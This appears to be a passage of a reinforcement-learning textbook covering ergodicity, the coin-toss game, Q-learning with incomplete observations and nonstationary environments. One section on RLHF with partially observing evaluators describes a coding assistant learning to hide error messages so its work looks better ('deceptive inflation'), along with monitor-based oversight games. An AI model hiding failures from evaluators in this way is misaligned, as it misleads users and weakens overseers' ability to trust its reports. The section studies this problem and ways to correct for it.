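The agent from the previous section flips a coin to choose between jumping into the pit and moving to B for good. Half of its runs end up earning 0 per step and the other half end up earning 2. The average over many runs is 1 per step, which no single run ends up earning. Most reinforcement learning maximises an average over runs, but a designer who deploys one agent gets only one run.

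### Ergodic rewards and ergodic chains

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if, for every step $t$ and with probability 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k$$

The left side averages over many runs at step $t$, and the right side averages over the steps of one endless run. A weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, requires the two sides to agree only in the limit as $t$ grows.

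This is a property of the rewards, while the ergodicity of the previous section concerned movement between states. The two are related. Once the policy is fixed, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, and Baumann and colleagues prove two theorems for chains with finitely many states:

- If the chain can get from any state to any other with no fixed rhythm, and the first state comes from its stationary distribution (the long-run share of time in each state), the rewards are ergodic.
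- If every run ends up circulating in the same set of states, again with no fixed rhythm, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic wherever the run starts.

If the chain starts in its stationary distribution, every step has the same expected reward, and by the law of large numbers for Markov chains, the average reward over a single long run approaches that amount. With any other start, the influence of the first state fades over time. An agent that acts at random in the original two-state example earns an average of 0.75 per step in the long run. If it starts in A, its expected first reward is 0.5, so its rewards are asymptotically ergodic but not strictly ergodic. The coin-flipping agent's rewards are not even asymptotically ergodic, because its runs can end in either of two places.

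These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since constant rewards are ergodic in any chain. Ergodicity concerns the total reward divided by the number of steps, so rewards can be ergodic even when their total is unbounded. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), describes an agent that switches at random between a state that gives a reward of $+1$ and one that gives $-1$. The agent's total reward is unbounded, but its average reward per step goes to zero. The rewards are therefore ergodic, and the example does not contradict the first theorem, although it appears to.

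### The coin-toss game

Averages can also mislead when every run faces the same odds throughout. In a game that both papers use, an agent starts with a wealth of 100 and stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth in each round. A fair coin then adds 50% of the stake or removes 40% of it. The reward is the change in wealth, so maximising the expected return means maximising expected wealth, which after $T$ rounds is

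$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = 100\,(1+0.05\,\alpha)^T$$

Expected wealth is largest when the agent stakes everything. After two such rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which matches the formula, but three of the four are below the starting wealth of 100. One win and one loss multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% per round while expected wealth grows by 5%.

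For any stake, a run with equally many wins and losses multiplies wealth per round by

$$\sqrt{(1+0.5\alpha)(1-0.4\alpha)} = \sqrt{1+0.1\alpha-0.2\alpha^2}$$

The maximum is at $\alpha = 0.25$, a result that gamblers know as the Kelly criterion.

| Stake | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.25% | 0.6% | 50,000 |
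| Half | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| Everything | 5% | −5.1% | $10^{-21}$ |

If the player stakes everything each round, only about one run in 7,000 ends above 100 after 1,000 rounds, and those few runs account for all of the expected gain.

The two theorems do not cover this game. Each reward depends on the agent's wealth, and therefore on its past. The designer can restore the Markov property by making wealth part of the state, but then there are infinitely many states, and wealth never settles into a stationary distribution. The rewards also have no upper limit, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning does not apply either.

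In the 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on the game for 100,000 episodes. They then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000, because the larger sample included more of the rare, enormous wins. Such wins during training had led PPO to favor the risky stakes that produced them.

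### The delivery robot

A robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on average once in 100 trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. Baumann and colleagues compare the expected points for one trip, about 89 on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually, while one that always takes the safe route can keep delivering indefinitely.

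However, an expected total over many trips already includes this loss. For $n$ trips on the direct route it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90 \times 0.99^k = 8910\,(1-0.99^n)$$

while the safe route earns $80n$. The safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards. If the designer compares the routes over equal time instead, the direct route fits in twice as many trips, and the safe route takes about 1,900 steps to overtake it.

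Discounting can hide the loss again. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, always going direct is worth 817 and always going safely is worth 800, so the policy that maximises discounted return sends the robot through the crowd. With a factor of 0.95, the values are 1,497 and 1,600, so the optimal policy takes the safe route.

Baumann and colleagues present the robot as a case of non-ergodic rewards because it cannot recover from being destroyed. The rewards are non-ergodic in the strict sense, but they are asymptotically ergodic by the paper's second theorem, because every run on the direct route ends in the same state. The average over many robots and the average over one robot's endless run both go to zero. The expected reward of a single early trip is the misleading number.

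### Transforming the reward

The most direct remedy for the coin toss is to train on a function of wealth whose average change is the same across runs and over time. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call this function an ergodicity transformation. For the coin toss, it is the logarithm. With everything staked, each round changes log wealth by $+0.405$ or $-0.511$, however rich the agent is. The average change is $-0.053$, so staking everything now counts as a loss for an algorithm that maximises the expected change. When Baumann and colleagues gave PPO the change in log wealth as its reward, the median final wealth rose to 5,645.

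This requires the designer to know how wealth evolves. Baumann and colleagues also propose a way to learn the transformation from data:

1. Record the return over a whole run.
2. Fit a smooth curve that estimates the average squared change at each level of return, $v(u)$.
3. Compute the transformation $h(x) = \int^x \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$, which shrinks changes where they tend to be large and stretches them where they tend to be small.
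4. Train on the changes in $h$ instead of the original rewards.

When all wealth is staked on each coin toss, the average squared change at wealth $u$ is $0.205u^2$. Its square root is proportional to $u$, and the integral of $1/u$ is the logarithm, so the method should recover the correct transformation. In the experiment, PPO with the learned transformation reached a median of 17,517, short of the 50,000 that staking a quarter of current wealth on every toss would typically earn.

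The method equalises the size of the changes, which does not guarantee that their average is also constant. Peters and Adamou show what is missing. Suppose wealth $x$ drifts at a rate $a(x)$ and fluctuates with a strength $b(x)$, both varying smoothly. A transformation that turns this into steady growth with constant noise exists only if, for some constant $c$,

$$a(x) = b(x)\left(c + \tfrac{1}{2}b'(x)\right)$$

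Purely multiplicative growth meets this condition. Adding a fixed wage violates it, because the wage matters a great deal to a poor agent and hardly at all to a rich one. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) describes another case with no suitable transformation of wealth, where the timing of a payment is uncertain but its size is not.

Baumann and colleagues also tested the transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the length of a part between training and testing. It helped slightly in balancing a pole on a cart. In reaching a target with a jointed arm, only the agent with the transformation coped when the arm was made longer. These results come from five runs each, and they are stronger evidence of robustness to physical changes than of a fix for the mismatch between the average over many runs and a single run. The method needs a complete run before each update. Its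 transformation depends only on the return so far, but in a complex task it might also need to depend on the state.

### Other remedies

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, mix an estimate of long-run growth into the usual objective, with a weight $\lambda$ that the designer chooses. The algorithm adds up the rewards in a window of $N$ steps and takes the $N$-th root of the total, keeping its sign. With a window of five steps, a total of 3,125 becomes 5 and a total of 5 becomes about 1.4, so rare large wins lose most of their influence. The result is only loosely a growth rate, since it ignores how much the agent had at the start of the window. The theory assumes that the chain is ergodic and that an ergodicity transformation exists, though the algorithm does not need to find it.

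The method learned a winning strategy in the coin toss when all the weight was on the growth estimate. It also raised median scores on a simulated moon landing and, for most weights, on the cart and pole. Sheng and Baumann describe the cart's rewards as relatively ergodic, so the improvement there may have another cause.

A third approach, by Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, keeps the reward unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode. Suppose a risky action multiplies wealth by 0.6 with probability $p$ and by 1.5 otherwise, while a safe action keeps wealth constant. The risky action has the higher expected value when $p$ is below 0.56, but typical wealth grows only when $p$ is below 0.44. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained this way switch to the safe action near the lower threshold.

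Repetition makes the enormous wins so rare that the agent hardly ever samples one. It does not change which action maximises the exact expected return, because the expected value of a product of independent rounds is the product of their expected values. The method therefore seems to work because the learner estimates expected return badly, and a learner with far more samples might choose the gamble again. The method also needs an environment where the agent can practise the same choice repeatedly.

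*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) addresses agents that never stop learning. A risk measure scores a random outcome by more than its mean. One example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. Of the worst 5% of trips on the direct route, a fifth end in destruction, so the CVaR at that level is 72 points, compared with 80 for the safe route. A risk measure is ergodic if the agent can compute it accurately from a finite stretch of recent experience and can use it to revise its judgment of which options are riskier.

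Rojas and Lee use the long-run average of each step's CVaR. In their experiment, an agent choosing between two worlds with different reward distributions switched to the other world when its risk setting changed from nearly risk-neutral to risk-averse. But they assume bounded rewards, which excludes the coin toss. They also assume either that the MDP is communicating or that the policy's runs all end in the same set of states, which excludes a robot that can either be destroyed or carry on safely forever.

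### Is the expected value to blame?

Many economists think the ergodicity argument is wrong about the cause of the problem. The robot needs only a long enough horizon to choose the safe route. Even the average-reward criterion, which is the expected reward per step over an endless run, gives the direct route a score of 0 and the safe route a positive score.

A longer horizon does not help in the coin toss because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, the average-reward criterion still takes an expectation first, so it also favours staking everything. But an agent can maximise expected utility instead of expected wealth, using a function that assigns a value to each level of wealth. With logarithmic utility, the best stake is a quarter of wealth. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, stress that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity.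 It ranks uncertain prospects, including ones that happen only once, without requiring anyone to experience the average.

On this view, maximising long-run growth is one attitude to risk among many. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a choice between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more on average and has a volatility of 20%, an investor who maximises growth would put 125% of their wealth into it, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with a risk aversion of 5 on the standard scale would put in 25%. The theories agree only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility.

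Peters and Adamou reply that the right utility function depends on how wealth evolves, not on taste. When the utility function is the ergodicity transformation for those wealth dynamics, maximising expected utility also maximises long-run growth. People should therefore seem more cautious when gains and losses multiply than when they add up, and Peters and Adamou cite experiments that found this. Doctor and colleagues dispute one of these experiments because multiplicative gambles are harder to judge, and that difficulty alone could make people cautious.

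Doctor and colleagues also give a case where the average growth rate is a poor guide to choosing. A person with \$10,000 faces three rounds. Option A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round. Option B multiplies it by 10 every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of dividing it by $10^{200{,}000}$, which is practically total ruin. Option A has the higher average growth rate but leaves the person with less than a cent, while Option B leaves them with \$10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Option B would almost surely end in ruin over an endless series of rounds, but this person plays only three. The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which also ranks A higher, though expected utility theory allows other utility functions.

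The growth argument gives no answer when runs can settle at different long-run averages. Suppose one action earns 1.4 per step forever, and another earns either 3 or 0 per step forever, with equal probability. The second has the higher expected average, 1.5, but half of its runs earn nothing. Peters and Adamou require all runs of an action to share the same growth rate, and the second action's runs do not. Choosing between the actions therefore requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, so the economists seem to be right on this point.

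The dispute matters little to a designer who wants lasting growth in the coin toss, because both sides would then reward the change in log wealth instead of the change in wealth. The failure comes from a mismatch between the original training reward and that aim. Staking everything is optimal for the original reward, so more accurate optimisation makes the typical outcome worse. PPO's median agent ended with 0.00025 instead of $10^{-21}$ because PPO did not find that optimum.

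## Learning from incomplete observations

In the coin-toss game, a designer can restore the Markov property by making the agent's wealth part of the state. This works only if the agent can observe the relevant variables, and often it can't. For example, a robot's camera does not show what is behind a door.

Suppose the agent in the original two-state example cannot tell A from B. It has two actions, "stay" and "move", and as before, "stay" gives a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B. The Q-table now has a single entry for "stay", which averages over two states with different correct values. If the last "stay" gave a reward of 2 and the agent has not moved since, the next one will too, but the agent cannot tell this from its current observation. The observations are therefore not Markov, even though the underlying environment is.

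### Beliefs and memory

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). The environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and produces an observation $y'$ with probability $P(s', y' \mid s, a)$, and the agent sees only $y'$. Work on learning in POMDPs usually counts the reward as part of the observation. An agent that knows $P$ can use Bayes' rule to compute its belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. If A and B are equally likely at first, one "stay" that yields a reward of 2 raises the probability of B to 1. Belief states have the Markov property, so any POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs.

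A learner does not know $P$, so it cannot compute its beliefs. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe the usual substitute, an agent state $z_t$ that the learner updates by a fixed rule:

$$z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, y_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The agent state $z_t$ might be the last few video frames or the hidden state of a recurrent neural network. Q-learning then treats $z_t$ as if it were the true state. This is harmless if $z_t$ is an information state, meaning that it predicts the expected reward and the next agent state as well as the whole history does. The belief state is an information state, but a window of recent observations usually isn't.

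### What Q-learning converges to

Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that Q-learning can converge even without the Markov property. Suppose the learner visits every pair $(z,a)$ infinitely often and uses a step size of about $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit. Suppose also that two long-run averages settle down for each pair: the average reward $\bar r(z,a)$, and the share $\bar P(z' \mid z,a)$ of visits that lead to each next agent state. Then, with probability 1, the table converges to the solution of

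$$\bar Q(z,a) = \bar r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} \bar P(z' \mid z,a)\, \max_b \bar Q(z',b)$$

This is the Bellman equation of an artificial MDP that replaces true states with agent states, and true rewards and transition probabilities with long-run averages. The learner finds an optimal policy for that MDP, but the policy may perform poorly in the real environment.

The standard proof requires the noise in each update to have mean zero given the history, which can fail at every step when observations are incomplete. But with a step size of $1/n$, the noise still averages to zero whenever the long-run frequencies converge, and the rest of the proof does not use the Markov property.

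For a fixed behaviour policy, Sinha and Mahajan's tutorial gives the artificial reward explicitly:

$$\bar r(z,a) = \sum_s \zeta(s \mid z)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $\zeta(s \mid z)$ is the share of time that the environment spends in hidden state $s$ when the agent state is $z$. In an MDP, the behaviour policy affects how often the learner tries an action in a state, but not the action's value there. In a POMDP it also affects $\zeta$, so two learners that explore differently can converge to different tables. In the two-state example, a learner that acts at random spends half its time in each state. It therefore assigns "stay" a value of 15, although staying forever is worth 10 in A and 20 in B.

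Kara and Yüksel illustrate the theorem with a machine that breaks down because of a hidden fault. While the fault is present, the machine is always broken at the next step, even if someone repairs it. The fault persists from one step to the next with probability 0.6 and appears with probability 0.1. A repair costs 1 and a broken machine costs 1.5 per step. A learner that sees only whether the machine works, and explores by repairing it half the time, converges to repairing it whenever it is broken. Averaged over the exploration data, repairs to a broken machine succeed 53% of the time. But right after a breakdown, the fault is probably still there, and a repair succeeds only 40% of the time. Waiting one step raises this to 60%. A learner that also remembers whether the machine worked one step earlier learns to wait one step before repairing, which lowers the total discounted cost from about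 1.66 to 1.59.

### How exploration can select the wrong policy

The loss can be much larger. Suppose all states look alike and the agent has two actions, L and R. Choosing L gives a reward of 1 if the previous action was also L, and choosing R gives a reward of 0.6 if the previous action was also R. Otherwise the reward is 0. The best policy is to choose L every time, which gives a reward of 1 per step.

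The hidden state is the previous action. If the behaviour policy picks L with probability $p$, independently at each step, then the previous action was L a fraction $p$ of the time. In the artificial MDP, L therefore has an expected reward of $p$ and R has an expected reward of $0.6(1-p)$. Both actions lead to the same single agent state, so their learned Q-values differ only by the difference between these expected rewards.

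| Probability of L while exploring | Apparent reward for L | Apparent reward for R | Learned policy | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | always R | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | always R | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | always L | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.12 | always L | 1 |

When $p$ is below 0.375, the learner converges to R, which is suboptimal. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help, because infinite visitation already holds.

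The agent can act well without the hidden information, because L is the better action whatever the previous action was. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is worth 10 and R is worth 8.1 after L, while L is worth 9 and R is worth 8.7 after R. The learner undervalues L because its data come from a behaviour policy that seldom chooses L twice in a row. If the agent state included the previous action, it would be an information state and the problem would disappear.

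Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) note in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* that the theorem for a fixed behaviour policy does not cover epsilon-greedy exploration, which changes along with the table. But the same arithmetic suggests that epsilon-greedy exploration can lock in an early preference. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the learner currently prefers R, it picks L on only 5% of steps. L then appears to yield 0.05 and R 0.57, which confirms the preference. An initial preference for L is confirmed in the same way. To switch away from R, the learner would have to act at random more than three quarters of the time.

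Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem. A policy that picks L with probability $p$ earns an average of $p^2 + 0.6(1-p)^2$ per step, which is lowest at $p = 0.375$. If $p$ starts below this value, gradient ascent on the average moves the policy towards R.

Sinha and colleagues ran Q-learning on a POMDP with six hidden states and two observations, using three different behaviour policies. These policies picked one of the two actions with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 after one observation and 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 after the other. The learned policies had values of 0, 1.064 and 2.633. The last value is the best possible for a deterministic policy that uses only the current observation.

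### When Q-learning still finds the optimum

An agent state can lose information about the history and still be sufficient for Q-learning to converge to the optimal Q-values. In the doctoral thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) assumes only Q-uniformity, which means that each action has the same optimal Q-value in all histories with the same agent state. Rewards and transition probabilities may still depend on the entire past. Q-learning then converges to the true $Q^*$ if it visits every agent state-action pair infinitely often, and the limit does not depend on the behaviour policy. In the proof, each history has its own Bellman operator, but all of these operators contract towards the same $Q^*$.

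One of Majeed's examples has a single action and four hidden states, which the agent perceives as only two. Of two hidden states that look alike, one gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to either perceived state with equal probability, while the other gives no reward but always leads to the more valuable perceived state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference in reward exactly offsets the difference in expected future value, so both have a value of about 4.74 and confusing them does the learner no harm.

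Such exact agreement must be rare unless someone designs the agent state to achieve it. The L and R example violates the condition, because L is worth 10 after L and 9 after R. Majeed leaves open whether approximate agreement would be enough for convergence to nearly correct values.

A more practical approach is to remember more. If the agent state contains the last $N$ observations and actions, the learned policy can be close to optimal when the environment has a property called filter stability. Imagine two observers who start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then watch the same observations and actions. If their beliefs grow closer, the filter is stable, and what happened long ago no longer matters much. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using the window is at most

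$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t L_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the average distance between the belief based on the full history and a belief based only on the window, under the least favourable policy. If $L_t$ is always $L$ and the discount factor is 0.9, the bound is $200L$, so $L$ must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1.

A longer window reduces $L$ when the filter is stable, but increases the number of table entries. With two possible observations and two actions, a window that reaches ten steps back can take about two million values, and the theorem requires the learner to try both actions in each of them infinitely often.

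In some environments, early observations stay relevant no matter how much time passes. Sinha and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the agent learns at the entrance whether to turn up or down at the far end of a corridor. If the corridor has $2n$ cells, a fixed rule that uses only a window of recent observations needs a window of more than $2n$ steps.

Sinha and Mahajan bound the loss for any kind of agent state, based on how badly it predicts the reward and the next agent state after the worst-case history. In the L and R example with $p = 0.3$, the artificial MDP predicts a reward of 0.3 for L when the true reward may be 1, an error of 0.7. The bound on the loss is then $2 \times 0.7/(1-0.9) = 14$, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound is more useful as a guide to designing agent states. When researchers trained a recurrent network to predict its own next agent state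 as well as Q-values, Q-learning improved significantly in the larger of their simulated grid worlds.

### Policies that change over time or act at random

In an MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal. With an agent state that is not an information state, this is no longer true. Suppose the agent that cannot tell A from B always starts in A:

- If it always stays, it collects 10. No other deterministic policy that ignores time does better.
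- If it moves with a probability of about 8.5% at every step, it collects about 11.9 on average.
- If it moves on the first step and stays from then on, it collects 18, as much as an agent that sees everything.

The last policy has to track time, but it does not need more informative observations. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan reported in 1994 that policies that change over time or act randomly can outperform fixed deterministic ones in POMDPs. Ordinary Q-learning cannot take advantage of this because its greedy policy is fixed and deterministic.

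Sinha and colleagues therefore study periodic policies, which cycle through $L$ rules. Their main example is an endless row of cells in two colours. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its current cell, which does not determine the right action. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knows its position earns a discounted return of 10, while the best fixed deterministic rule based on colour earns 4.022. The best policy with a period of three earns 7.479, and one with a period of nine earns 9.607. A longer period does not always help, since the best policy with a period of four earns only 6.184. In the T-shaped maze, a policy with a period of three can reach the goal however long the corridor is.

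To learn such policies, their algorithm keeps $L$ Q-tables and updates them in rotation. It converges, but the limit still depends on the behaviour policy, which must be periodic for the tables to differ. On the POMDP with six hidden states, the algorithm with a period of two learned policies with values of 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532 when trained with three different behaviour policies. The first is far better than any fixed deterministic rule, but the last is worse than the policy ordinary Q-learning found with uniformly random exploration.

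Many practical algorithms also reward the policy for staying random, a form of regularization that encourages exploration. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves that Q-learning with such a bonus converges to the solution of a regularized artificial MDP, though this limit still depends on exploration. The learned policy is random, which can help or hurt. In the example with A and B, if the learner explores uniformly and the learned policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, that policy would move in about 18% of steps and collect 11.3, more than the 10 from always staying. In the L and R example with $p = 0.3$, the same method would pick L 47% of the time and earn about 0.39 per step, less than the 0.6 from always choosing R.

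These results all concern lookup tables. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) replaces the table with a weighted sum of fixed features. Estimating the value of a given policy still converges if the influence of the past fades fast enough. Q-learning generally has no such guarantee, for reasons a later section explains. One exception is features that sort states and actions into bins, since these give the learner a lookup table again.

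### When the evaluator sees only part

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, the person who judges the agent can also lack information. An evaluator compares two attempts at a task, an algorithm infers a reward from many such comparisons, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when they see only part of the agent's behaviour. For example, a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands while its user reads only a short log.

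The usual model of the evaluator's choice between attempts $\tau$ and $\tau'$ is

$$\Pr(\tau \text{ preferred to } \tau') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left[G(\tau)-G(\tau')\right]}}$$

where $G$ is the true return and $\beta$ measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better attempt. With full observation and unlimited comparisons, the choices determine $G$ up to a constant, which is enough to determine the optimal policy. An evaluator who sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ must instead judge the attempts that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one seems. If the same observation always follows from the same attempt, standard RLHF then learns the apparent return:

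$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau'') \mid \text{the evaluator's belief after seeing } o(\tau)\right]$$

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth $-2$, and a failure with a hidden error is worth $-3$. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have skipped the installation or hidden a failure, so it values an empty log at $-1.5$.

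| Behaviour | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.5 |
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors. It would favour showing them only if the evaluator thought that more than two thirds of empty logs concealed a failure.

An evaluator that is too suspicious of empty logs causes a different problem. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks 90% of empty logs conceal a failure. Skipping installation is now the best choice, but the evaluator values it at $-2.7$ and values trying to install and showing the errors at $-1.2$. The assistant therefore learns to attempt installations that will probably fail.

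Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation: compared with a truly optimal policy, the learned one makes the evaluator overestimate more and achieves a higher apparent return. They call the second overjustification, where the learned policy makes the evaluator underestimate less but achieves a lower true return. They prove that if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these patterns. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy:

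$$\text{apparent return} - \text{true return} = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

The preferred policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal one, so the left side is larger for it. On the right side, its overestimate must therefore be higher or its underestimate lower. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. "Deceptive" here refers to the effect on the evaluator's beliefs, and the proof does not assume that the agent intends to deceive.

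This failure is a reward mismatch. In Lang and colleagues' model, the software assistant sees the full state and its policy is optimal for the reward it was given, but that reward measures how good the work looks. A better memory would only help it earn more of the wrong reward. The L and R learner, by contrast, had the right reward but failed to maximise it, and remembering its last action would solve its problem.

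The mismatch occurs only if the evaluator is wrong about the policy that produced the work. An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would realise that its empty logs always conceal failures, and hiding errors would then score 1.5. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the designer knows what the evaluator believes after each observation, the algorithm can account for those beliefs when it infers the reward. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the optimal policy in three of four versions of the installation problem, while standard RLHF found it in none.

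The correction failed in the remaining case because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine the reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If the evaluator thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and values such a log at 6, the two kinds of success might each be worth 6, or one might be worth 0 and the other 12. Even unlimited comparisons of logs cannot distinguish between these rewards, and some of the possible rewards make hiding errors optimal. According to the theory, one of the three successes had a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

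A person watching a complex task does not assign a probability to every possible state of a computer, so a practical model of beliefs must be simpler. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents beliefs as a list of features that the evaluator thinks the behaviour had. It discusses an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Standard training would reward the hand for being in front of the ball. A designer who knows what the evaluator believed can instead treat the approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good. This proposal is theoretical, and it needs an accurate account of what people believe they saw.

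Evaluators can also misjudge behaviour they see in full, because its consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and examines the decisions users make after talking to an AI system and how those decisions turn out. Showing the evaluator a complete transcript would remove partial observation, but the evaluator might still approve of advice that later proves harmful.

Language-model agents are becoming harder to inspect fully as their tasks grow longer. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that evaluators increasingly rely on partial evidence because checking an agent's actions and their consequences takes so much effort, and it cites experiments in which language models misled human evaluators. It models oversight as a game between the agent and a monitor. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort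 judgements based on partial observations with a few high-effort ones based on full observations. They also suggest letting the evaluator ask the agent about whatever the log leaves out, but this helps only if the evaluator can get truthful answers, and no one yet knows how to ensure that.

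## Environments that change or respond to the learner

However little the learner or the evaluator could see in the last section's examples, the environment kept the same rules throughout. Four kinds of change can break that assumption and move the $Q^*$ that Q-learning approaches:

- **Outside change**, which would happen whatever the learner did. A warehouse moves its shelves, or a robot's joints wear out.
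- **Other agents that learn.** A shop's pricing algorithm faces competitors that adjust their prices to its own.
- **People whose preferences the learner alters.** A news feed changes what its readers want to read next.
- **Environments that react to the policy itself.** Drivers who know that a type of self-driving car always gives way cut in front of it.

A designer can sometimes restore stationarity by including in the state whatever changes, such as the agent's wealth in the coin-toss game. If the state included readers' tastes, fixed transition probabilities could describe how those tastes develop, but the learner rarely observes them. This method does not work for the self-driving car, because the other drivers respond to how likely the car is to give way and not only to what it does.

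### Old evidence and new

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 on its first $N$ visits and 0 afterwards, while an alternative always gives 0.5. With a step size of $1/n$, the learner's estimate of the action's value is the average of its rewards, which takes $N$ more visits to fall to 0.5. If $N$ is 10,000, a greedy learner takes the action about 10,000 more times after the change and loses 5,000 units of reward. With a constant step size of 0.1, each visit after the change multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so it drops below 0.5 on the seventh visit and the learner loses only 3.5 units.

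The drawback, as before, is that random rewards keep the entry from settling. Suppose the action instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and these probabilities never change. It is then the better choice, but with a step size of 0.1 its entry has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so if the learner keeps updating it, it is below 0.5 nearly a fifth of the time. A step size of 0.01 reduces that fraction to about 0.2%, but the learner then needs 69 visits to respond to the drop in the first example. The best step size depends on how often the environment changes, which the learner usually does not know.

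Exploration raises the same conflict. If the abandoned action starts giving a reward of 1 again, the learner can detect the change only by trying that action. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, it tries it about once every 20 steps, so the seven tries it needs take about 140 steps. A learner that explores less and less, as it should in a fixed environment, takes longer to detect each new change.

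### How much change a regret bound allows

When the environment changes, there may be no single policy that is best throughout. Theorists therefore often use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each moment. To bound it, they limit the total change with a variation budget $B$, which adds up the differences in rewards and transition probabilities from one step or episode to the next. One large change can use as much of the budget as many small ones.

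According to *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), no algorithm can guarantee a dynamic regret over $T$ steps below about

$$B^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

leaving out everything except $B$ and $T$. The exponents come from an environment that changes just as the learner catches up. Divide the run into blocks of $L$ steps, each with a new best action. In $L$ steps, a learner cannot reliably detect a difference in reward of about $1/\sqrt{L}$, so a difference of that size costs it about $\sqrt{L}$ per block. Each change also uses about $1/\sqrt{L}$ of the budget. With $T/L$ blocks, the budget runs out when $L = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and the total loss is $T/\sqrt{L}$, which equals the bound.

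Over a million steps, a budget of 1 allows blocks of 10,000 steps and a loss of 0.01 per step, while a budget of 1,000 allows blocks of 100 steps and a loss of 0.1 per step. If $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, the loss per step does not shrink as $T$ grows, and *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) calls such an environment unlearnable. In a single run without resets, the lower bound in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) also grows as $D^{2/3}$, where the diameter $D$ measures travel time between states.

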